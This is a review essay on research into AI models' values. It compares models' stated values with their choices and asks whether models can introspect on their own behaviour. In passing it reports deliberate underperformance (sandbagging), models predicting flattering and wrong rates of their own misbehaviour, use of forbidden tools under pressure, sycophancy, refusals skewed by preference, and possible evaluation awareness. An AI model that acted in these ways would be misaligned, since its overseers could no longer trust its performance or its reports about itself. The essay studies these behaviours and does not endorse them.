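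Another of Lazar's studies comes closer to what May wants. He and his colleagues collected requests for help in evading rules, including both reasonable rules and unjust or absurd ones. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both cases. If one of them refuses to help a tenant evade an absurd rule, that is hardly evidence that it found the rule fair, because it would have refused anyway. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models distinguished better between the two kinds of rule. Because Lazar's team varied how reasonable the rules were, the study is better evidence of what the models respond to than a model's essay on unjust rules would be.

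Even a model that is fully competent at reasoning about values might not hold them. Lazar separates the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and says his group has mostly studied the first. A confidence trickster, for example, may understand honesty very well because his work depends on knowing what honest people would say.

### Whether a model's verdict is evidence about morality

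A model's verdict might also be evidence that the surgeon mustn't operate. Anyone who accepts Harman's conclusion will deny this, as he does for human verdicts. Even if human moral judgements do have some weight, a model's verdict isn't independent evidence, because the model learned its verdicts mainly from people's writing and from people's ratings of its replies.

Let *W* be the claim that the operation is wrong, *T* everything people have contributed to the model's training, and *V* the model's verdict against operating. If the wrongness could affect the verdict only by way of what people wrote and approved of, then

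$$P(V \mid T, W) = P(V \mid T, \neg W)$$

For someone who already knows what people think, the verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no evidence. It can still be useful to someone who doesn't know, as a survey summary would be. A model might also find a consequence of people's moral beliefs that none of them had noticed. It can then set out the argument, which we can judge without trusting the model.

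Perhaps a model could correct the errors in its training text by looking for the most coherent view. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested that true statements fit together in a web and that lies don't. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, accepts that this may work for subjects like geography. If one text places New York west of San Francisco, that claim will conflict with many other facts. But he thinks that truths about values may not fit together like this. One writer may say that we should be frank with the dying and another that we should spare them distress. Both may be right about something that matters, so the conflict doesn't show that either has made a mistake. If Queloz is right, people who look for reflective equilibrium have the same difficulty, since they also use coherence to decide which judgements to give up.

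Lazar asks whether we would learn anything about moral concepts if models trained in different ways came to represent them similarly. We would learn little if the models had trained on much the same text. We would learn more from a model that disagreed with its sources. If a model trained only on texts from before 1700, when few writers opposed slavery, condemned slavery anyway, its position would resemble that of the slave owner who concludes that slavery is wrong. We would still want to see its reasons, because faulty training could also make a model disagree with its sources.

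## How far AI systems' stated values match their choices

In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a questionnaire about abstract moral values and a set of short stories about particular wrongs. They found that each model's answers were reasonably consistent within each test, but that its answers on one test contradicted its answers on the other. In most later experiments, researchers similarly ask a model what it values, give it choices to make, and measure how well the choices match the stated values.

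### Stated and revealed preferences in economics

The distinction between stated and revealed preferences comes from economics. A woman may tell an interviewer that she always pays extra for free-range eggs, while her receipts show that she buys the cheapest box. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) point out in *Alignment Revisited* that economists and marketing researchers have long known that stated and revealed preferences often differ. People's statements tend to reflect their ideals or what sounds respectable, while their purchases also reflect their budget and the alternatives on offer.

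Receipts can mislead too. The shop may have run out of free-range eggs, or she may think the label is a fraud. To infer what she prefers from what she bought, we need to know what her options were and what she believed about them. Her choices also have to be consistent. If she takes brown eggs over white, white over speckled, and speckled over brown, no ranking of the eggs fits her choices. Economists still take purchases seriously, partly because a purchase costs the buyer something and an answer to an interviewer doesn't.

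### General principles and particular cases

Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions and paired each with several concrete ones. For example, they paired the question of whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five with questions about whether an autonomous car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians if it would hit one other person, or two. To estimate how strongly a model favoured a principle in general, they asked each general question in ten wordings and counted the answers. They compared this estimate with how often the model's concrete choices fitted the principle.

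The two proportions differed by 0.37 on average for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and by 0.36 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that endorsed a principle 90% of the time might therefore follow it in only 53% of concrete cases. GPT-4.1 had a larger difference than Gemini on questions about reciprocity (0.62 compared with 0.29) but a smaller one on moral dilemmas (0.24 compared with 0.42).

They also used a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a model favours a principle with probability *q* in general and *p* in concrete cases, the divergence is

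$$D = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The divergence measure counts a departure from a principle more heavily if the model had endorsed the principle firmly. A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.51, while a fall from 0.7 to 0.3 gives 0.34, although both are falls of 0.4. The two models look less alike by this measure, with averages of 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini.

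Some of the paired questions don't compare a value with a choice. In one pair, the model is asked whether people prioritise looks over money when they choose a partner, and is then told to be Peter and pick between two women. A model could answer that most people care more about looks and still consistently have Peter choose the richer woman. It is also consistent to accept killing one person to save five but not killing two. The question about gender stereotypes is a better test. If a model answers that language models should avoid them, and then completes a sentence about a nurse with "she" and one about an engineer with "he", it isn't doing what it recommends. But "she" and "he" were the only options, so it couldn't have given a neutral answer.

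Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, ran a larger comparison that included human participants. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible actions for each. Every action expressed one of the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, benevolence or power. Ten leading models of 2025, five American and five Chinese, chose among four actions at a time. They also answered Schwartz's questionnaire, in which respondents say how closely they resemble the people in 40 short descriptions. The researchers kept the answers of 47 Americans who did both tasks.

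Each respondent thus had ten scores from the questionnaire and ten from the choices. The correlation between them was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. By this measure people are only slightly more consistent than models, although the title suggests that models know what is right and fail to do it. A correlation across only ten values is also imprecise, and a measured 0.32 is compatible with a true figure anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.8.

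The questionnaire and the scenarios may also be measuring different things. Someone who loves adventure will probably still choose the cautious option when a stranger asks about unpaid tax. The results give some support to this explanation. In the scenarios, the ten models' patterns of choice correlated with one another at 0.99 or more, and the average human pattern matched the models' at 0.99. If respondents from such different backgrounds agree this closely on average, the situations probably determine much of what they choose. (Individual people varied far more, but they also gave the same answer to a repeated scenario only 69% of the time, so some of that variation is noise.)

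The models' questionnaire scores varied by about 9% across five wordings, while their choices varied by 2.5%. This is a reason to prefer the choices as a measure of something stable in the model, though even a very stable choice could be one that the scenario leads everybody to make.

### Costs inferred from decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used medical decisions to try to separate what models value from what they believe. They gave models cases of possible heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. In one conversation the model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out, or deferred the decision.

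If *p* is the probability of disease, the expected costs of the three decisions are

$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{FP} \qquad \text{rule out: } p\,c_{FN} \qquad \text{defer: } c_{D}$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ the cost of missing a disease, and $c_{D}$ the cost of deferring. The researchers assumed that a model usually, though not always, takes the option with the lowest expected cost, and worked out which relative costs best fitted its decisions.

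An invented case shows how this can expose a mismatch. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and deferring does 0.6. By a model's stated values, missing a disease is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The model estimates that a patient has a 10% chance of being ill, and it rules the disease out. By its stated values, the expected harm is 2 for ruling out, 0.9 for diagnosing and 0.6 for deferring, so it should have deferred. Its decision makes sense only if a missed disease does less than 6 units of harm. But if it had estimated the chance of illness at 2%, ruling out would have had an expected harm of only 0.4, and the decision would have matched its stated values. Without the model's estimate, we couldn't tell a mistaken report of its values from a low estimate of the chance of illness.

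The table shows how many of each model's decisions matched those implied by its reported costs, and how many matched those implied by the fitted costs. The last column repeats the fitted-cost comparison for decisions the models made after the researchers told them the true probability of disease, with costs refitted to those decisions.

| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, true probability given |
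|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

In every row, the reported costs match fewer decisions than the fitted costs do. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, they match fewer than picking one of the three options at random would. However, the fitted costs have a built-in advantage because the researchers chose them to fit these decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some domains, and it is easy to find costs that fit a model that nearly always does the same thing.

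*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* reports a fairer test, since it predicts choices that were not used in the fitting. Four models, each with and without extended reasoning, chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software tools. Each option had four features, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. A simple statistical model fitted to the choices in 400 problems predicted 80% of the choices in 100 new ones. The language models also said which feature had mattered most to them, and their answer matched the statistical model's in 61% of cases. When the researchers replaced one of the drug's features with the symmetry of its packaging, the models almost never named symmetry. So the models' reports carry some information about their choices, though clearly less than their earlier choices do. Part of the mismatch may come from cases in which two features mattered almost equally.

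Yamin and colleagues also found that the revealed costs were not fixed. When they told the models the true probability of disease, the models deferred less, so the revealed cost of deferring went up, even though nobody had mentioned costs. Learning a patient's exact chances may well change a doctor's decision, but it shouldn't change how bad she thinks it is to defer. When the researchers told the models which costs to use, the models' decisions usually moved towards those costs, but often stopped short or went too far, and sometimes moved the wrong way.

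### Rating a reply and then choosing it

Huang and colleagues compared very general statements with very specific choices. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, collected statements and choices about the same replies. They gave 5,144 situations to 35 configurations (language models with fixed settings). A model first rated each possible reply separately on a six-step scale, then chose between pairs of replies, seeing each pair in both orders.

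For ten of the 35 configurations, the ratings predicted the choices well enough to meet all of the study's requirements. Seven fell short of at least one requirement, and the other 18 didn't give enough usable answers to show whether their ratings matched their choices. Fifteen of the 35 were models without training as assistants, which often fail to answer in the required format. All 17 configurations with enough usable answers tended to choose the reply they had rated higher, in each of the four collections of situations. The typical one did this about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half, where chance would give 50%.

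The models were less consistent when they wrote their own replies. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a reply about support and financial advice, but when it had to choose between replies, it chose a different one in all eight comparisons that included it. When it wrote its own answer, it wrote about legal options, safety and regaining control. Across configurations, the rankings of the ten Schwartz values correlated at 0.73 between ratings and choices but only 0.43 between ratings and free answers. Some of this drop may come from the software that the researchers used to find values in free text, because different programs often disagreed about the same answer and one found no value in almost half of the answers. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore don't claim that a model has a single set of values that appears in all three tasks.

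The researchers also tested whether models would later stand by their own answers. All 17 configurations that met the test's requirements preferred their earlier answer to the researchers' alternatives, usually by a large margin. This could reflect settled values, or the model may prefer a familiar style or an answer that deals more closely with the details of the case. Models often preferred their own answer even when it expressed different values from their ratings. All 18 configurations with enough data were also influenced by the order of the replies, favouring either the first or the second, in one case by 16 percentage points.

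### From preferences to advice, refusals and performance

Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models had more coherent preferences. Coherent answers to one kind of question might still have no effect on anything else a model does. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether preferences affect other behavior in five frontier models from two unnamed developers.

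The researchers first asked each model which recipient it preferred in every pair of 72 donation recipients, and also had it rank 36 of them directly. The ranking from the paired comparisons and the direct ranking correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 in every model. The researchers then gave the models other tasks in separate conversations, without telling them to act on their preferences.

The first task was donation advice. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to support, the models' recommendations correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. These correlations are very high, but "Which should I donate to?" is nearly the same question as "Which do you prefer?" The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which the researchers acknowledge may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.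 The result still matters in practice because a user who asks for advice may not realise that it follows the model's general preferences.

The models often refused to give advice, so the researchers repeated each request until they got an answer, up to 100 times. All five models refused more often when the request involved recipients they liked less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. When three of the models refused a request about their favourite recipients, they nearly always said that the decision was a personal one. With their least favourite recipients, they gave that reason only 51% to 61% of the time and appealed more often to neutrality. A user could not tell what a model preferred from a single refusal, because the preference appears only when someone counts thousands of replies.

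The link was mostly absent in the third domain, task performance. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages after reading that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear difference. In one of the first two, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The researchers also tried longer tasks that required tools, including hacking challenges, and found no significant difference for any model. With only 69 such tasks and ten recipients per model, they warn that they could have missed a small effect.

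Slama and colleagues suggest that training in helpfulness may overpower the models' preferences, or that the preferences are shallow associations learned from text. The models may also have had no spare effort to give. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that even a forceful instruction to do their best didn't raise models' scores on standard tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding. If a model already does its best on such questions, a cause it likes can't improve its score, but a cause it dislikes could still lead it to underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging. Slama and colleagues did not measure sandbagging directly, but they wanted to know whether preferences could lead to it, and they found little sign in these tasks that they would.

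Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues inferred models' priorities among values from their choices in moral dilemmas, and found that these priorities were related to risky behaviour, including on a separate test of how models respond to harmful requests. As Slama and colleagues point out, this is a comparison between models. It may help a developer decide which of two models is riskier, but it doesn't establish that a single model's stronger preferences influence its behaviour more than its weaker ones.

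### What happens when a model may say "it depends"

In most of these experiments, a model had to pick one of the options, even if it had no preference between them. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied how this forced choice affects the results. They used Chiu's test, which covers 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To find a model's stated ranking, they asked it which of two values should take priority when they conflict. To find its revealed ranking, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system has to take one of two actions. Another language model had labelled each action with the values it supports. For example, reporting a lie might count towards truthfulness, and letting it stand to save a life towards care.

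They ran the test on 24 models in three versions. In the first, the models had to choose a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, and the match between the two rankings varied widely from model to model. In the second, the models could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas. The match improved markedly, with the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rising from about 0.2 to about 0.7. In the third, the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, and the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

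A small invented example shows how forced choice can create a gap. The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of values and *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks. Suppose a model puts truthfulness first and care second, and is indifferent between privacy, creativity and adaptability. If it has to rank all five, the order of the last three is arbitrary. It might rank them 3, 4, 5 when asked in the abstract and 5, 4, 3 in the dilemmas. The squared differences add up to 8, so the correlation is 0.6, even though the model never changed its mind about anything it cared about. If it may call the last three equal in the abstract questions, they share a rank of 4, and the correlation rises to about 0.89.

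The third version failed for a different reason. The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, and many models gave so many of them that few choices remained. If a model answers "it depends" to 95% of the dilemmas, only 150 choices are left for ranking 16 values. A correlation near zero then reflects the shortage of firm choices and doesn't show that the model's choices conflict with its stated values.

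Much of the measured gap therefore comes from how the models were asked about their values. The same model, with the same values and dilemmas, scored 0.2 or 0.7 depending on which answers it was allowed to give to an abstract question. A thoughtful person who had to say whether privacy matters more than security might also give an answer that predicted little about what she would do. The method also affected whether more capable models were more consistent. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, they were in the second version (a correlation of 0.58) but not in the first.

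The higher figure isn't the true one either, because removing the comparisons on which a model had no firm view also removes those where its words and choices were most likely to differ. The 0.7 suggests that the priorities Llama stated firmly carried over to its choices in the dilemmas, but it doesn't show how few of its priorities may have been firm. Across the models, 48% to 100% of answers to the abstract questions were neutral.

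Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking and telling it always to choose the action supported by the higher value. This rarely helped, and Anthropic's Claude models became less consistent. The models themselves seem partly responsible here, since the instruction was explicit. But the instruction was also strange, because someone who thinks privacy usually matters more than creativity doesn't think the slightest risk to privacy outweighs any amount of creative work. A model that ignored the rule may have been closer to what it meant by its ranking than one that obeyed it.

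### Similar verdicts, different reasons

Even when a model's verdicts match, there can be a mismatch in the reasons it gives. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of a man who could steal a drug to save his wife. They used other language models to sort more than 600 replies into the six stages of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. People reason about punishment and self-interest at the lowest stages, social expectations and rules at the middle stages, and abstract principles such as human dignity at the highest.

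The sorters put 86% of the models' replies in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for human adults. Model size and prompt style made little difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally underlies it.

That may be right, but the figures don't establish it. A model that learned ethics largely from books would probably argue from principles, and those principles might still guide its choices. Overall, the models' reasons and choices were fairly closely associated, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers found a mismatch in only some models, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, which gave high-stage reasons for choices the researchers classed as lower-stage. That classification is questionable, because Kohlberg's stages describe how people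 justify their choices, and a person can defend stealing the drug, or not stealing it, at any stage.

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared language models' and people's judgements of another person's motives. Five models and 867 people in two groups read about a physician who knew of fraudulent billing. He either kept quiet or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The respondents rated his moral character and his motives from 1 to 6.

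The models' average character ratings for the four versions of the story correlated with those of the first human group at between 0.90 and 0.95. But a correlation over four averages can be high even when a model barely distinguishes between some of the versions. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 while giving almost the same rating to a physician who kept quiet and one who went to the newspaper.

People and models differed more in the motives they attributed to the physician. People thought the physician who reported the fraud had a stronger sense of duty than the one who kept quiet, but no stronger wish to help others. They also suspected him of more hostility towards his colleague. Every model rated his wish to help others higher, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points, and rated his hostility little or no higher. In four of the five models, hostility ratings were also less strongly associated with negative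 judgements of the physician than they were in people.

These are opinions about a physician, so they don't directly show what the models value. But they bear on the assumption that a model with human-like verdicts will keep agreeing with people in new cases. Suppose a doctor reports a real fraud mainly to ruin a rival. The human ratings suggest that people would think less of him, and most of these models might not. Wu and Dreher didn't test such a case, and many of the models' ratings were close to the top of the scale, which makes relations between the ratings harder to measure. Such a case would still be a better test of whether the models share people's values than another story in which everybody approves of the whistleblower.

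### Whether choices are better evidence than statements

Economists would class most of the "revealed" preferences in these experiments as stated preferences. If a researcher describes two imaginary flats and asks which one you would rent, your answer is a stated preference, because you won't have to live there or pay for it. A model that picks an action in a written dilemma is in much the same position. Its choice affects nobody and the model gives up nothing, so the choice is another statement, this time about a particular case.

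A model's statement of its values and its choice in a dilemma are both responses to a prompt, and the same training may have shaped both. When the dilemma is whether to conceal falsified trial results, the answer a developer would want is obvious. A model that doesn't value honesty may therefore expose the fraud nearly as often as one that does, in which case its choice is little better evidence that it values honesty than its saying "I would not deceive you."

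Choices can be much better evidence when the approved answer is less obvious or when it conflicts with something else the model was trained to do. In the clothes shop, for example, mentioning the cheaper coat goes against the model's instructions. Suppose a model with honesty as a value mentions it 90% of the time and a model without it 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 3, compared with 1.04 for the bare statement in the earlier example. A model might still mention the coat to please the customer, so researchers would need other tasks in which honesty and pleasing people conflict.

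Large numbers of choices can also show patterns that don't appear in any single answer, as did the refusals that Slama and colleagues counted. The models gave respectable reasons for refusing, and it is hard to see why they would have arranged hundreds of refusals to suggest a preference that the researchers were looking for. The pattern doesn't prove that the preferences caused the refusals, since both could come from what the models learned about the recipients. But it is harder to explain as a learned phrase than any single answer is.

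When people use a model for advice, giving that advice is one of the model's actions. If it tells a user which charity deserves her money, she may send the money there, even if the model would have chosen differently in a dilemma. The donation experiment is therefore fairly direct evidence of how such a model behaves as an adviser, but much weaker evidence of how it would keep a company's accounts. To find that out, researchers would have to give it accounts to keep, including some in which an honest entry makes the task harder to finish.

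## Whether AI systems can report their own values

Suppose a man tells us, correctly, that he looks at his phone within ten minutes of waking. He could have guessed this from what most people do. To find out whether he knows anything about himself in particular, we would ask about a habit that varies more from person to person and see whether he answers more accurately than a stranger who only knows what people are generally like.

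A language model's account of itself needs the same check. Its training text includes a lot about AI assistants, so it could correctly predict that it would stay polite to a rude customer without drawing on any knowledge of itself. Even when a model's stated values match its choices, then, the statement may not come from self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, therefore compared models' predictions about themselves with predictions that required no self-knowledge.

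### Predicting one's own behaviour

One of the nine evaluations Blandfort and Pawar used tests sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A model answers multiple-choice questions in a subject such as law or astronomy. Whenever it gets one right, the user insists that another option is correct, and the researchers record how often the model gives up its correct answer. Other evaluations cover discrimination, lying under pressure, and breaking a company's rules when a customer demands it.

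The researchers then asked each model how often it would give way in each subject, and correlated its predictions with the measured rates. They tested six small or mid-sized models, and ran three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without extended reasoning, for twelve entries in total. They used part of the data to choose the wording of their questions, and wrote down their main expectations before scoring the rest.

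The models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour when they had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they could read the exact test questions. A model scores well on this measure if it predicts higher rates for the subjects on which it gives way more often. A model that predicts 0% for every subject therefore scores zero, even if it gives way only 2% of the time.

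These scores would mean little if there had been nothing for the models to know. For each model and evaluation, the researchers estimated a ceiling, which is the correlation that a perfect predictor could expect given the random error in the measured rates. They also estimated how much of the reliable variation was specific to one model:

$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and *c* is the ceiling. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the specific share is about 0.56. The specific share was about 0.04 for a test of general knowledge, because models mostly do worse on the same subjects, and about 0.97 for a test in which the model worked as an airline's customer service agent and customers pressed it to break the rules.

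The airline test gave models the most to know about themselves, but their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.01 when they worked from a description and 0.11 when they had the test material. The test had only seven conditions, and the models saw only how each conversation began, so these low correlations are weaker evidence against self-knowledge than they seem. A person who had read only the first line of a long argument might also struggle to say how she would behave at the end of it.

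### Taking the self out of the question

To find out whether the 0.24 reflected self-knowledge, the researchers kept the information the same and changed whom the question was about.

| Information given | Model's answer about itself | Same question about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

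When the models had the exact questions, their answers for "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour about as well as their answers for themselves did. The difference between the two correlations with behaviour was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.03.

Other models' answers about themselves correlated even more strongly with a model's behaviour, at 0.35. Some of that advantage probably comes from averaging, since the errors of several models partly cancel out. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with each model's behaviour separately, which avoids this problem. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of the others. If the models had been describing themselves, the first figure should have been clearly higher.

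The researchers also showed models a record of their own measured behaviour in other conditions. The models' predictions then correlated with their behaviour at 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated at 0.28. Sonnet 4 may simply be better at reading such records, so each of the six smaller models also read the records of all six. They predicted no better from their own records (0.24) than from another model's (0.25).

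The most accurate predictor, at 0.53, was the average measured behaviour of the other models. Someone who can't test a new model might therefore learn more from tests of similar models than from asking the new model about itself.

PropensityBench tests whether a model under pressure will use a forbidden tool when a permitted one would do the job. Every model predicted that it would almost never do so. GPT-5.5 never did in the ten test conditions, but among the models whose behaviour varied enough to score, the predicted rates were 42 percentage points too low on average. These predictions were as uninformative as the flashes that Pettersson's assistants reported to Chadwick, since the models predicted good behaviour whether or not they misbehaved.

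### Flattering answers

Asking models about themselves consistently made their predictions more favourable. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models given only a description predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. With the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is to a model's credit, they rated themselves 7 points higher from a description, so they weren't just giving lower numbers whenever a question was about them.

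A model's flattering answer about itself can be more accurate than its answer about AI agents in general. In one evaluation, an exam gave the most points for an answer the model believed to be wrong. Models that were given a description of the exam underestimated how often they would give such an answer by 2 percentage points on average. When they were asked about AI agents in general, their answers overestimated the models' own rate by 31 percentage points. Over all nine evaluations, asking about agents in general removed most of the average understatement, but the typical error was about the same, at 27 percentage points compared with 25 when models were asked about themselves, so a single answer was not much more reliable.

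The wording may explain part of the shift. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, the researchers changed only whom the final question was about. The models answered exactly zero 72% of the time when it was about them and 49% of the time when it was about an AI agent. "Would you?" seems to elicit a statement of policy, like the shopper's claim that she always pays extra for free-range eggs. A model's "I would not" may therefore be a fair report of the rule it was trained to endorse but a poor forecast of what it would do.

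The researchers analysed the flattering shift after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation. They did predict beforehand that models would understate their rates overall.

### What the low scores leave open

The leading models' self-reports were only 0.02 better than those of the smaller models, but the interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so the true improvement could be several times the overall score of 0.04. This comparison also uses only four evaluations, partly because some leading models behaved so well in the others that there was no variation to predict. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to describe themselves better (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few entries this could be chance.

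Models may also recognise the evaluations, which are public. A model that did could have predicted its ordinary behaviour correctly and still scored badly. Blandfort and Pawar say their controls can't detect this. They also can't fully distinguish a model that doesn't know how it behaves from one that knows and misreports it.

In one study, researchers tried to teach four models self-knowledge by fine-tuning them on their own behaviour. Each model had to predict how much its answers to a set of questions depended on whether "yes" or "no" was the answer that endorsed a behaviour. Models differ a lot in this respect, so general knowledge of AI assistants is little help. After training, Gemma's predictions for new categories of question correlated with its behaviour at 0.95, up from 0.76 before. But the training also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions could partly describe how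 they behaved before it, and the benefit didn't carry over broadly to other evaluations. Gemma's correlation before training is in some tension with the claim that models' self-descriptions are generic, and suggests that whether they are generic depends a good deal on what the models are asked.

### Evidence for self-knowledge

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about much smaller matters, such as what the second character of their reply would be if someone asked them to continue a list of animals. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted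 its own behaviour better than Llama predicted GPT-4o's, by 49.4% to 36.6%.

Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour barely helped, as its accuracy levelled off at about 35%. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on a different model's answers, without telling it about the change. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting its old behaviour.

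Binder and colleagues think the model may simulate its reply internally and then read off the second character. That would explain why models failed to predict features of longer replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the same possibility as a reason to interpret the result cautiously. Working out an answer and reporting part of it is a real ability, but it falls far short of a model knowing its own values.

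*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) gives another reason for caution. A model may predict itself better than another model can predict it simply because the two learned from different data. When models judged whether sentences were grammatical, a model's judgements matched the probabilities it gave those sentences no better than other models' judgements did.

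Jan Betley and colleagues studied something closer to values. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), they fine-tuned models to have a certain tendency, such as making risky decisions, and found that the models could describe it when asked. Models they had trained to write insecure code could say that their code was insecure.

These models may not have introspected at all. Training on risky choices might strengthen a general association with risk, which leads the model both to choose long-odds bets and to describe itself as bold. Later work by Bozoukov and colleagues gives this some support, finding that a single content-specific direction in a model's internal activity could capture the effect. The self-description would still be good evidence of the tendency, because the same association would cause both. It would stop being good evidence if further training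 changed the self-description without changing the model's choices.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* describes one study as the most carefully controlled positive result so far. In that study, researchers trained models on examples of accurate reports of how much weight they gave to different considerations when making decisions. The models' reports for new kinds of decision then correlated with the actual weights at about 0.75. The training also helped them report weights that nobody had deliberately given them, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other. This is perhaps the most encouraging evidence that people can learn a model's priorities by asking. However, in *Can LLMs Introspect?*'s own experiments, a simple program given only the model's input did as well as the model's own reports.

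### Planting a thought

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic. He took the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and added it to a model's activity while the model responded to a simple, unrelated request. He then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials it named the concept.

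Lindsey could check the model's answer because he knew what he had planted. His paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025), requires a report to be correct and to depend on the internal state it describes. A model that correctly calls itself a "transformer-based language model" doesn't meet the second condition if it learned the phrase in training. A report also doesn't count if the model worked out its state by reading its own earlier words.

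*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that could correctly state its temperature, a setting that controls how random its writing is. Further tests found that its answer followed the style of what it had written, so the model seems to have guessed the temperature from its text, as any reader could have.

In Lindsey's experiment, the model couldn't have found the planted concept in the visible conversation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) used similar interventions and identified internal components that affect whether a model reports a planted concept and where it says the change occurred. So some reports depend on internal states. But noticing a concept that someone has just planted is different from a model knowing that it would put honesty before sales, because the concept is active when the question is asked, whereas a value may have no effect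 until a relevant situation arises.

### Why these results may not conflict

In the experiment by Binder's team, the right answer depended on a single short reply that the model could perhaps work out on the spot, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked for a rate over many situations. They suggest that no single run of the model contains such a rate, because it exists only in how the model would respond across those situations. Similarly, a woman can find out what word comes to mind after "salt" by letting it come to mind, but she can't find out that way how often she gives in during arguments.

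Binder's own results fit this explanation. His team also trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Llama therefore had no advantage in predicting whether it would give way to a user, which was also the subject of the sycophancy evaluation.

Betley's models had to describe, in general terms, a strong tendency that researchers had recently given them. The models in *Strangers to Themselves* had to say in which situations an existing tendency was stronger or weaker. A model that correctly described itself as unusually willing to take risks, but could not say whether it took more risks with money or with health, would do well in Betley's experiment and score near zero in *Strangers to Themselves*.

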